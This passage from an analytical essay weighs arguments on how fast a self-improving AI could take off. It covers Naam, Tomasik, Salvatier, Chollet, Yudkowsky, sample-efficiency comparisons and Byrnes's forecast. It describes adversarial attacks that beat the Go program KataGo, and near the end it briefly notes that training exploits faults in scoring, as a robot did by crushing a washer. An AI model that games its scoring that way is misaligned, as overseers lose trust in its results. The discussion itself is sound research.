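Of the three, only Naam worked out what rising difficulty would do to a self-improving AI. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. He then imagines an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it. Twice the design ability pays for an improvement by a factor of only √2, or about 40%. The next version improves by 19% and the one after that by 9%. Each factor is the square root of the one before, so the total improvement is

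2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2

The AI can redesign itself forever without more than doubling its intelligence. In his follow-up post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, Naam presented graphs that a reader had made for various levels of difficulty. In these graphs, almost any difficulty that rose faster than intelligence prevented a runaway.

The ceiling arises partly because Naam gives each version only one fixed round of effort. If the AI instead keeps working and builds on what it has already done, its intelligence rises in a straight line with no ceiling. Under his square rule, the work needed for each further point of intelligence rises in proportion to the AI's level, but so does the work the AI can do in a year, so each point takes the same time. Naam is still right that his rule produces no explosion.

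The square rule itself comes from an analogy with computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods need about four times the computing for twice the problem. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives several reasons to distrust such analogies:

- Results about difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and good approximations can be far cheaper. Finding the shortest tour of many cities is a famously hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the best possible length.
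- Better code and specialised chips can make a program many times faster without changing how its difficulty grows.
- Naam's calculation holds the AI's resources fixed, although a capable AI could obtain more computers.
- People can change the problem. A warehouse robot may navigate badly, but with barcodes on the floor it always knows where it is.

The warehouse is a useful answer to the argument from detail, because the barcodes remove many details the robot would otherwise have to handle. But somebody first has to know which details matter and then stick down the barcodes.

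Naam's other argument is about companies, which he regards as existing superhuman intelligences. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This loop kept Moore's law going, but the time for each doubling stayed roughly constant. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes a 2010 version of the argument, in which Naam noted that the growth of both Intel and Google was slowing. Vinding adds that even with a million times as many agents working on better software, hardware production and energy would soon become bottlenecks.

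Intel is good evidence that a system can contribute to its own improvement without causing an intelligence explosion. It is weaker evidence about a system that does all the work of improving itself, because Intel's engineers did not think faster when the chips improved. The novelist Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, praised both of Naam's posts but compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations with the Drake equation, whose terms are too uncertain for anyone to trust the answer.

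### Bostrom's arguments and Tomasik's replies

Tomasik summarized Bostrom's chapter as six arguments for a fast or fairly fast takeoff and responded to each, partly as devil's advocate. He acknowledged that Bostrom might be right.

| Bostrom's argument | Tomasik's reply |
|---|---|
| One missing insight about algorithms could bring dramatic progress | There is little precedent. Even neural networks came in stages, and the greatest advances in machine learning perhaps halve the error rate |
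| Past a certain threshold, an AI could suddenly absorb the whole internet | Weaker readers would have absorbed most of it already, because companies put even modest gains to use |
| Human-level AI would attract much more money for hardware | Perhaps 10 to 50 times more, and investors would not wait for human level |
| More researchers would join and they would work harder | New recruits would need years of experience to produce leading ideas |
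| The AI's own work would come to dominate, and growth would become exponential | The world economy and Moore's law also feed on themselves, and neither has exploded |
| One project could leave the world behind, because few outsiders are working on its particular system | IBM's quiz-playing system Watson took 15 people about four years, and it was a far smaller leap |

Several of these replies assume that many useful systems will appear before human-level AI does. If so, the boosts Bostrom expected at human level will have arrived earlier and in smaller steps, which makes a sudden jump at that level less likely. The later stages could still be fast, because the money, hardware and researchers will remain available when AI starts to do most of the research.

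Tomasik concedes that progress could look extremely rapid to people even if it became very slow by the AI's own clock. He thinks the strongest case for an explosion, as seen from outside, is that digital minds can run fast and copy themselves. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would be worth 10,000 engineers if output grew in proportion to speed, and with enough hardware it could copy itself until it far exceeded all human experts combined. He adds Hanson's qualification that faster minds might bring a single jump in output rather than permanently faster growth, but accepts that one jump could be enough to transform the balance of power between people and machines.

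This concession matters more for the speed of takeoff than any of his six replies. Suppose recalcitrance is so high that the step from human-level to far superhuman AI needs a hundred years of human thought. A mind running 10,000 times faster would finish in less than four days. If 1% of those hundred years were instead training runs and experiments that no amount of thought can shorten, the step would take just over a year. Problems that can be solved by thinking therefore do little to slow a fast enough mind, so the argument from detail has to rest on the details that require waiting.

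### What forecasters and researchers thought

Tomasik also charted people's views on takeoff speed against their years of commercial software work as of 2014. People with more experience tended to expect a slower takeoff. He listed Naam with 13 years and Yudkowsky with about two, and found no industry-scale projects for Bostrom. Richard Loosemore was a clear exception, since he had about 30 years in software and expected a rapid intelligence explosion.

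Tomasik put the chart together in a few hours, mostly from memory, and chose mainly people whose opinions he already knew. He guessed some of their positions. He counted Elon Musk as expecting a fast takeoff because Musk predicted human-level AI within a few years and worried about what would follow. He counted only about 20 of Bill Gates's 33 years at Microsoft as software experience, because Gates had spent much of his time on business.

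Even an accurate chart could not have shown who was right. Experience might teach people how hard it is to get software to work, or, as Tomasik himself suggested, it might make them less inclined to think about the big picture. Roman Yampolskiy told him that Uber drivers seldom worry about self-driving cars. Tomasik also noted that believers in a fast takeoff were generally younger and clustered around two research institutes, so their views may have spread among friends.

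He compared the chart with a survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which asked experts to suppose that human-level machine intelligence existed and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The experts disagreed widely about the shorter period, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 24 points. A takeoff lasting months would also fall within two years, so the median expert gave it a chance of 10% at most. But the question covered every route to such machines, including new hardware and human ideas, not only fast bootstrapping.

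For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They did not ask for a probability within two years or thirty, so the results are not directly comparable with the older survey. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen researchers distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI.

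Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. In Tomasik's chart, the people with the most practical experience tended to be sceptical, but in 2025 the people building the most advanced systems were more confident. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail firsthand. Others pointed out that believers tend to join these companies, that the companies need to impress investors, and that academic culture rewards criticism. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, who were not chosen at random, and only 25 agreed, so the sample may not represent either group.

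### The premises that later events weakened

Tomasik doubted that a single approach would bring large gains, but one general approach, neural networks, has achieved far more than he expected. In 2014 he described them as, in some sense, just fancier versions of older statistical methods such as logistic regression. Large neural networks have since become the common basis of systems that write essays, programs and mathematical proofs. But no single insight produced these gains, which took years and needed enormous increases in data and computing power, along with many smaller improvements.

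Software has also made great progress on protein folding, Naam's favourite example of a stubborn problem. He had pointed out that chemists still found it hard even though they had gained trillions of times more computing power per dollar since the 1950s. Gwern's counterexample is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It learned from structures that experimenters had worked out over decades in the laboratory, so it did not have to solve the exact physical equations, which remain as hard as Naam said.

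Naam was also wrong about incentives. He expected little work on human-like AI because nobody would want a car with opinions of its own. He was thinking of sentient machines, but companies found they could sell general ability without anyone settling whether the machine was sentient. One start-up founder told Field and colleagues that AI laboratories needed to raise another $20 billion every year. This supports Tomasik's prediction that heavy investment would come before human-level AI.

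Tomasik was also right about reading. Early language models trained on large amounts of internet text that they understood poorly compared with a person, and later models understood it better.

Hanson's picture of thousands of separately improved modules has fared worse. Neural networks acquired thousands of skills from one training process, without engineers designing a module for each. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning could not work, because each skill would need its own engineering. That may be too harsh, since Hanson never ruled out learning, but he wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries".

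## 2017: why detail goes unnoticed until the work is under way

Tomasik and Naam relied on their years in software when they predicted that a self-improving AI would meet resistance. But experienced people also misjudge how long a job will take. Salvatier (2017) explained why in *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*, mostly with examples from carpentry and physics.

### Stairs and boiling water

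John Salvatier spent much of his teens helping his father work on buildings the family owned. His main example is a flight of basement stairs, which sounds simple: two long boards, some shorter ones to step on, and brackets to hold them. Then the builder starts work and runs into one snag after another:

- The ends of the long boards need an angled cut, and there is no obvious way to mark the angle.
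- A board that looked straight turns out to be bent, because timber warps as it dries.
- The screws go in slightly crooked and pull the brackets out of line. Drilling guide holes first prevents this, but a builder who learns it too late must also move each bracket an inch or so, because a new screw follows the old hole.
- Screws longer than two inches come out through the top of the step, where they can stab someone in the foot.

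Each problem is easy to solve once the builder knows about it. Most of the delay comes from meeting the problems one after another. In Salvatier's account, the crooked screws appear only after a second trip to the timber shop. Sceptics of fast bootstrapping rely on this kind of sequence, but this one is less strict than it looks, because a helper could have tried a screw in scrap wood during that trip.

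Salvatier expected readers to think that only human crafts are like this, so he turned to boiling water. Someone in the early 1800s, with a crude thermometer and no scale, would see small bubbles while the water was still cool enough to touch, then patches of larger bubbles and a hissing noise, with no clear moment when boiling began. Water boils at a higher temperature in a glass pot than in a metal one. If the experimenter first cleans the glass with sulfuric acid, the water gets even hotter and then boils in small explosions. A drop of water trapped between two other liquids can reach at least 300 °C without boiling.

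### Why experience doesn't cure it

Salvatier wrote that "the important details you haven't noticed are invisible to you". Even when these details cause trouble, they can look like random noise. Early scientists used thermometers filled with brandy and other spirits, and considered making them a standard. In the eighteenth century, the Swiss physicist Jean-André De Luc showed by careful work that alcohol thermometers respond unevenly to heat and that their readings depend heavily on the strength of the alcohol.

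Soon after people notice a detail, they may also stop seeing it because it comes to seem obvious. A programmer struggles with an unfamiliar software package, gets used to it, and later can't understand what was so hard. At the extreme, people have skills they cannot describe at all. Practice makes a familiar job faster, but it also makes people forget how long the details took the first time, which is what a planner needs to know to estimate a new kind of job.

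People with different experience also notice different details. When the family built another set of stairs, Salvatier wanted to calculate the angle of the cut with trigonometry, while his father wanted to hold the board in place and trace it. Salvatier saw that the angle was hard to find, and his father saw that a calculation ignores the shape of real wood. A team with varied experience may therefore overlook less than any one member. A thousand identical copies of an AI system would lack this advantage.

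Salvatier thought people could learn to notice more detail by deliberately looking for what they would normally miss, and he said he had mostly fixed the problem in himself. If he is right, overlooking detail is partly a bad habit, and a better thinker might lose it. But his only evidence is his own impression, and people can't easily count the things they have failed to notice.

### What project overruns measure

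If planners regularly miss important details, large projects should regularly exceed their estimates, and they do. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and estimates had not improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2023), in *How Big Things Get Done*, used records of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds and found that only 8.5% met both their budget and their deadline.

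Overlooked detail is only one possible cause. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl thought that deliberate understatement explained their figures better than honest mistakes, because promoters want governments to approve their projects. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied people with less reason to mislead anyone, psychology students who were asked to predict when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it could, they predicted only 49.

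Overruns also depend on how much of the work is new. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report an average cost overrun of 1% for solar power and 120% for nuclear power. A solar farm repeats the same small unit thousands of times, so its builders discover most of the details early and reuse what they learn. An AI building its successor would also repeat much of its work, such as preparing data and running tests, but the parts that made the successor better would be new.

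These percentages are too small to turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. With a 45% overrun, a takeoff forecast to last six months would last less than nine. The sceptic's argument depends on much larger overruns, which are rarer but more common in software. In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's data, 18% of information-technology projects exceeded their budgets by more than half, and the average overrun among those projects was 447%. A delay of that size would turn six months into almost three years.

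### From carpentry to takeoff

Salvatier's essay never mentions AI, but his readers applied it more widely. Someone reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *reality has a surprising amount of detail*, because proposals for doing good often failed to allow for details that could multiply or even reverse their effects. After the release of GPT-4, participants in an online discussion applied it to AI takeoff. One of them said the best argument against many stories of a fast takeoff was the gap between how long things take and how long people feel they should take.

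A reply in the same discussion was that even if robots add just 10% to their number every year, growth is still exponential and won't stop for a very long time. But as with Tomasik's equation, the speed depends on the rate, and at 10% a year their number takes more than seven years to double.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed a version of the argument that applies more directly to building AI. Narayanan suggested that the outside world limits how fast developers can improve a system. Developers of a self-driving car or an agent that books travel have to let it fail in real conditions so that it can learn. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix the faults. The issue was still open in 2026, when 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*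 listed the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### A plan with 200 details

Suppose a plan succeeds only if the planner gets 200 separate details right, and that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. If the planner gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is

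0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so a planner who almost never makes a mistake fails about seven times in eight. This fits the sceptics' experience that plans made of easy steps still go wrong. But the same sum also shows how quickly the difficulty can disappear. If the planner gets each detail right 99.9% of the time, the chance of success rises to 82%.

| Assumption | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
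| 200 details, each right 99% of the time | 13% |
| 200 details, each right 99.9% of the time | 82% |
| 200 details, each right 99.99% of the time | 98% |
| 2,000 details, each right 99.9% of the time | 14% |
| 200 details at 99%, but the planner notices and fixes nine errors in ten | 82% |
| 200 details at 99%, in 20 groups of ten that are right or wrong together | 82% |

Cutting errors tenfold removes most of the difficulty if the plan stays the same length. But Salvatier thought that harder missions have more details that matter, and the fourth row shows that ten times as many details would cancel the gain. Progress therefore depends on whether an AI's error rate falls faster than the number of details rises. Nobody knows the error rate or the number of details for building a better AI, and the 200 and the 99% are only illustrations.

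Catching nine in ten mistakes during the work helps a planner as much as making a tenth as many. A planner who discovers errors only when the finished plan fails has to start again. Getting each detail right 99% of the time then means about 7.5 attempts on average, compared with about 1.2 at 99.9%. If each attempt takes a month, the less accurate planner succeeds after seven or eight months, which is still fast, but if each takes two years, as building a factory might, the same planner needs about 15 years.

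These averages treat errors as random and different on each attempt, but an overlooked detail causes the same error every time. Retrying then helps only if the planner can work out what went wrong. A carpenter who has never heard of warping, for example, will keep drawing lines on bent boards until somebody tells him about it or the failure reveals the cause.

In the last row of the table, errors occur together, so the 200 details amount to 20 things to get right and success is much more likely. But when separate attempts share errors, making more attempts helps less. If 20 copies of an AI each try the plan, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94% if their mistakes are independent, but if they all make the same mistakes it stays at 13%, the chance for a single copy.

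### Chollet's argument from situation

In November 2017 François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, published the essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He thought Good's argument treated intelligence as a property of a brain in a jar and assumed that intelligence could grow without limit whatever the brain's surroundings. In his view, a mind can solve problems only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture.

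François Chollet asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus. The brain is built for hands that grab and eyes that move with the head, so it might not survive more than a few days. He also said that children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence. If a mind gets most of its ability from its surroundings, an AI that improves only its own code is working on a small part of the system.

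Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. He set out only to test whether Chollet's reasons against an explosion were sound, not to prove that one would happen. He agreed that no mind works independently of its environment but pointed out that some minds work in far more environments than others. For example, humans can function on the Moon even though they didn't evolve to live there, while octopuses can't.

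Yudkowsky answered that the part of the human brain that controls movement may well be too specialised to control an octopus body. He added that people could still learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes, or use Keras to train a program to do it. On isolated children, he answered that human babies have always grown up among people, so they didn't need to evolve an innate version of what those people would supply. This doesn't show that a designer couldn't build it in.

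Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, found some valuable criticism in the essay but called this use of the theorem "not a promising sign". The theorem's average covers almost entirely problems with no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns.

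Yudkowsky illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the chance of another head as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, the learning rule predicts heads with a probability of about 67%. A rival rule that always predicts 73% does better if the true figure is 73%, but the learning rule almost catches up within a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the learning rule's prediction moves toward 7%, while the rival's stays at 73%. The learning rule would still miss a simple alternation of heads and tails, which a person would spot at once. So one learner can be more general than another without anyone giving it the details in advance.

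This is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence is impossible. It does less to answer the objection about time, because the rule still needs the flips. Flipping a coin a couple of hundred times takes minutes, but if each flip were a month-long experiment, the same number would take about 17 years unless the experimenter could run many at once.

Chollet's other argument was that improving one part of a system makes some other part the bottleneck. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but said that, for this reason, it typically doesn't lead to an explosion. He gave science as an example.

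Suppose each round of AI research takes ten days: six for writing code, three for training and one for testing. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the round still takes 4.6 days, and training becomes the slowest part. If AI then makes training ten times faster, the round takes 1.9 days and testing becomes the bottleneck. Each improvement moves the bottleneck, as Chollet said, but also shortens the round. His argument rules out an explosion only if AI eventually reaches a part of the research that it cannot speed up.

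### Can short rules produce most of the detail?

Venkatesh Rao, a writer who often cites Salvatier's essay, questioned its premise in *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, written after OpenAI released its video generator Sora. He described an animation of the sea generated by code that fit in a 280-character tweet, although the code also used existing software libraries. The animation seems full of detail, but arguably it contains no more information than those 280 characters. Rao answered the title's question with a qualified no.

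If the world is like this, a learner that finds the short rule immediately gets all the details that follow from it. Salvatier's boiling water partly supports the idea. Steam bubbles form most easily at tiny pockets of gas on a rough surface. Metal pots have plenty of these pockets, clean glass has few, and a drop surrounded by liquid has none. This one fact about bubbles explains why the water boiled at such different temperatures. Many of the details in the 200-detail plan may likewise belong to a small number of groups.

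But generating detail from a known rule is much easier than working out the rule from the detail. Experimenters had to boil water in many kinds of vessel before anyone could know what the cases had in common. A rule that produces a convincing sea also can't predict where a particular wave will break tomorrow, because that depends on the local wind and seabed. Similarly, the reasons timber warps are well understood, but someone building stairs still has to look at each board to see which way it bends.

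### When a small advantage is enough

Gwern objected to a different part of the sceptics' case, the inference that if a problem is hard, being better at it won't matter much. Small differences in skill can have large consequences when agents compete. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can become very rich.

Gwern also pointed out that small advantages add up over repeated attempts. According to their ratings in 2016, the chess program Komodo would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his best, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. (The 94% is strictly an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win, so the figure for matches is only approximate.)

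Gwern's other example was the brain. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as clever. Humans have 113 times as many as a cat, and although the returns probably diminish there too, humans have transformed the planet. He concluded that an AI can matter without endless or accelerating improvement if it stops improving well above our level.

The 200-detail plan shows how this could work outside a game. An AI that gets each detail right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of completing the plan. An AI with half that error rate, which gets each detail right 99.5% of the time, has a 37% chance, nearly three times as high.

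However, an AI can have enough of an advantage to beat its rivals without reaching the goal much sooner. Gwern's argument is therefore a better reason to think that AI could become powerful despite hard problems than to think that it would do so within months.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the risks of AI, accepts Gwern's point about approximations and small advantages but questions how far anyone can predict a noisy world. No amount of intelligence helps in guessing the flip of a fair coin, for example. The essay considers a story in which an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy to set off a long chain of accidents that ends in a civil war in Brazil. It doubts that anyone could model the world accurately enough to plan this.

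Nintil expects clever surprises mainly in systems that are easy to simulate or strongly governed by fixed rules, like computer code and games. For example, hackers once built a working computer inside an old image format and used it to take over a phone. But code can also pass every test and still contain a bug. Nintil concludes that an AI could be dangerous without extraordinary foresight, if it planned better than people and acted much faster.

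## 2012 to 2025: learned systems and the reply from the human brain

The main reply to the argument from detail starts from the fact that people do eventually learn to build stairs. It runs as follows:

1. Human brains already cope with messy detail. People cross busy streets, follow mumbled conversations and mend taps they have never seen before.
2. They mostly can't say how they do it, so nobody could have given them the details as a list.
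3. Evolution had no such list either. It produced a brain that learns.
4. A machine that learns could therefore acquire the same kind of skill without anyone foreseeing each difficulty.

This kind of skill is *opaque competence*, meaning that it works although neither its owner nor its maker can say how. The four steps give a good reason to think that overlooked detail won't stop AI altogether. The argument for a fast takeoff needs a fifth step, that the machine would learn much faster than people do, and most of the disagreement is about that step.

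### Polanyi and Moravec

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called unexplained skill *tacit knowledge*, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given lean, the curvature needed to stay upright falls with the square of the speed, so at twice the speed a quarter of the curvature is enough. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and reading it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

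Tacit knowledge is a serious problem for anyone programming a skill by hand, because the experts can't put the rules into words. Cyc's staff, for example, could enter only what they were able to state.

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could play decent draughts and solve problems from intelligence tests, but no robot could see or move about as well as a one-year-old child. This pattern, in which things people find easy are hard for machines, is called *Moravec's paradox*. His explanation was that sight and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning only very recently. Sight and movement feel easy because the brain handles them without our noticing, so people are likely to underestimate the detail in the tasks they do best.

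### What trained networks added

For decades programs struggled even to tell a picture of a cat from one of a car. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects far better than earlier programs. The network adjusted millions of internal numbers until its answers matched the labels on a huge collection of photographs, without being given a description of a cat. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned by predicting the next word of a text rather than from rules of grammar, could translate, answer questions and write plausible news articles.

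These systems confirmed the fourth step of the reply for vision and language. Their makers did not foresee every difficulty and still can't fully explain how the networks succeed.

But people still supply much of the detail, as examples instead of rules. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how data companies hire specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, or lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. The experts write sample answers and marking schemes, and the model then tries each task hundreds or thousands of times. Someone still has to notice that a model is bad at something and arrange the training, which is slower than the reply suggests.

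### A short recipe can take a long time to find

The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011. An adult brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Recording one bit for each would take 19 terabytes, or 25,000 times the size of the genome, so our DNA can't store a fully trained brain. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College, adds that genes don't vary with the language people speak, so anything we inherit for language must work for every language. We probably inherit a way of learning, along with some useful expectations about the world.

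This encourages people who hope for a simple design, but a short recipe can be very hard to find. Someone trying to guess a twelve-digit password at one guess a second would need about 16,000 years on average to find it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to ours.

AI researchers don't have to search as blindly as evolution did. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built on the brain's principles might work, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people will probably design the learning method themselves, and that an automated search is unlikely to produce the whole method as a black box. If he is right, the time evolution took doesn't predict how long AI will take. But then the brain also isn't evidence that designers will find such a method quickly, because nobody has ever found one by design.

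### Two decades of upbringing

After evolution had produced the human brain, each person still had to learn. Patel compares how much experience people and AI systems need. The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) gives similar figures but disputes the usual conclusion.

| Skill | A person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million words by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) |
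| Driving | About 20 hours of practice, after 16 years of ordinary life | Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles by themselves |
| StarCraft II | Competitive in well under a year | About 18 years of human games, then 13,300 years of play against itself |

The human brain is far ahead of learned systems in *sample efficiency*, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. In language, the gap is between 50,000-fold and about a million-fold. This matters for overlooked details because a detail that turns up once gives a learner only one example.

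The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of these comparisons are unfair because the person has years of general experience and the network has none. Its best evidence is an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) altered a simple platform game. They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, disguised the surfaces that players could stand on, and turned gravity sideways. When they hid the main visual clues all at once, the game took people more than 20 minutes instead of less than two, and players explored almost at random. Removing most of these clues made little difference to a learning program, which had never relied on them.

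This weakens the first step of the reply, because some of the detail that seems new to the brain is already familiar from elsewhere. Ladders, for example, are for climbing in nearly every game. But nobody inherits expectations about how to train a better AI or forms them in childhood.

Byrnes replied in the discussion below the essay that prior experience can't explain everything. He said no known learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he said, companies would have used it, because it would be much easier than what they did. The essay's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving, which is still hundreds of times more practice than a teenager gets.

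Larger networks need less data, so the brain's size might also explain part of the gap. Patel thinks it explains little, and a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 shows why. They found that a language model's average prediction error is roughly

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Making the model infinitely large removes the middle term. In a model with the best balance of size and data, the middle term is β/α times as large as the last one, so an infinitely large model could reach the same error with less text by a factor of

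(1 + β/α)^(1/β) ≈ 8.5

for the published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Patel rounds this to ten, which is tiny next to a gap of 50,000 or more. One of his readers objected that prediction error is a poor yardstick, because people are worse than language models at guessing the next word. Gwern suggests another possibility in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*: an enormous network might generalise more as people do if developers trained it quite differently, in very large steps on a small and varied set of data. So far this is a proposal, not a result.

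Upbringing also includes the accumulated culture to which Hanson attributed the human rise, and *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a similar explanation. A person who builds stairs well has usually had a father or a workmate to warn them about the screws. The human brain cited in the reply has therefore already learned many details that other people discovered slowly.

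### From walking to designing chips

Building a better AI involves chips, code and experiments, none of which our ancestors dealt with. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the brain's skill extends to such unfamiliar work. He notes that people with the same unmodified brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has an obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

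This is strong evidence that the ability to learn carries over. It is weaker evidence for the effortless competence that makes the reply attractive, because designing chips isn't effortless for people the way walking is. They divide the work among thousands of specialists, write down what they can, and run long series of tests because they know that intuition will miss things. A toddler falls many times a day and learns from each fall immediately. A chip designer may wait months for the factory to return a working sample, and when feedback is that slow and scarce, even excellent brains have to find the details one at a time.

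Moravec's paradox also provides a good argument for fast bootstrapping. If people find chip design and AI research hard because evolution did not prepare us for them, then the human standard in these subjects is low, and a machine might surpass it more easily than it could match a toddler's balance. An AI could then excel at research while still being very bad at physical work such as plumbing, which is roughly what a fast takeoff through software would require.

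### How an AI may differ from a brain

An AI may lack expectations that people never notice they have. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, according to Patel, but robots still can't do complex, open-ended work after training on millions of hours of demonstrations. These gaps can stay hidden for a long time, because engineers don't think to test what they take for granted.

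An AI also has advantages. Byrnes lists more neurons, greater speed, stronger curiosity, and the ability to make copies that pool what they have learned. Patel adds that a company can afford to train a model very inefficiently because it spreads the cost over billions of uses. Needing to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer would make a human student unemployable, but it is practical for a model because the model has to do it only once.

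Copying works best for common tasks. The details that delay building a successor are often new, so there are no existing examples to buy and not many later uses over which to spread the cost of collecting them. If each detail needs its own collection of examples, the AI loses much of its advantage where the sceptics expect trouble.

Byrnes said that people who expect language models to become generally intelligent imagine an AI learning to run a restaurant from a mass of owners' emails or in a simulated restaurant, whereas a human owner just starts work and figures it out. A commenter replied that this difference is unimportant if AIs can collect the data and build the simulation quickly and cheaply. Byrnes agreed, but doubted that they could, since the right data may be slow to gather or may not exist.

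### Go programs with a blind spot

AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and later Go programs were even stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a rival program to find weaknesses in the superhuman program KataGo. Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The rival's most effective trick was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't treat the ring as in danger until it was too late.

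The trick worked even when KataGo made about ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned it and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault by training the program on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring attack still won 65% of its games against the repaired program of December 2023. The developers added positions from that attack too, and researchers trained another attacker, which used a larger ring. It won 56% of its games against the program of May 2024, even when KataGo searched much more deeply. People could easily have found the right moves in these positions.

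The attacks won less often against the repaired program than against the original. But the program had no written rule that the developers could find and correct. They could only add examples and hope that it would learn the right general lesson, which it did not.

KataGo had become superhuman by playing against itself, which kept it from learning about the ring. Neither side in those games had learned the trick, so the fault almost never led to a loss. Self-play can therefore produce enormous skill and still miss a detail that decides the game, even when the rules are complete and the simulation is perfect.

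One defence of learned systems is that an opponent searched deliberately for this weakness, and most real tasks, such as fixing a leaking tap, have no such opponent. Building a successor is a partial exception, because training searches for high scores and will exploit a fault in the scoring. The robot that crushed the washer to stop the drip and the ring attack both succeeded by finding a case that the judge got wrong.

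### Byrnes's 30 person-years

If the brain learns by a fairly simple method, someone might find it and leap ahead, as Byrnes expects. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different, brain-like kind of AI will. Byrnes says language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

He argues that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning method repeated about a hundred million times. Language models, in his view, get their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to a useful level but gives them no obvious way past it. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in board games. It would look unimpressive for most of that process, but a system that can reach human understanding on its own can probably go beyond it with little change.

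Byrnes therefore guesses that getting from the point where the method seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics chip might be enough even for training, a full training run would take perhaps a couple of weeks, and the whole transition would last two years at most. He says he doesn't know when it will begin, but suggests 5 to 25 years.

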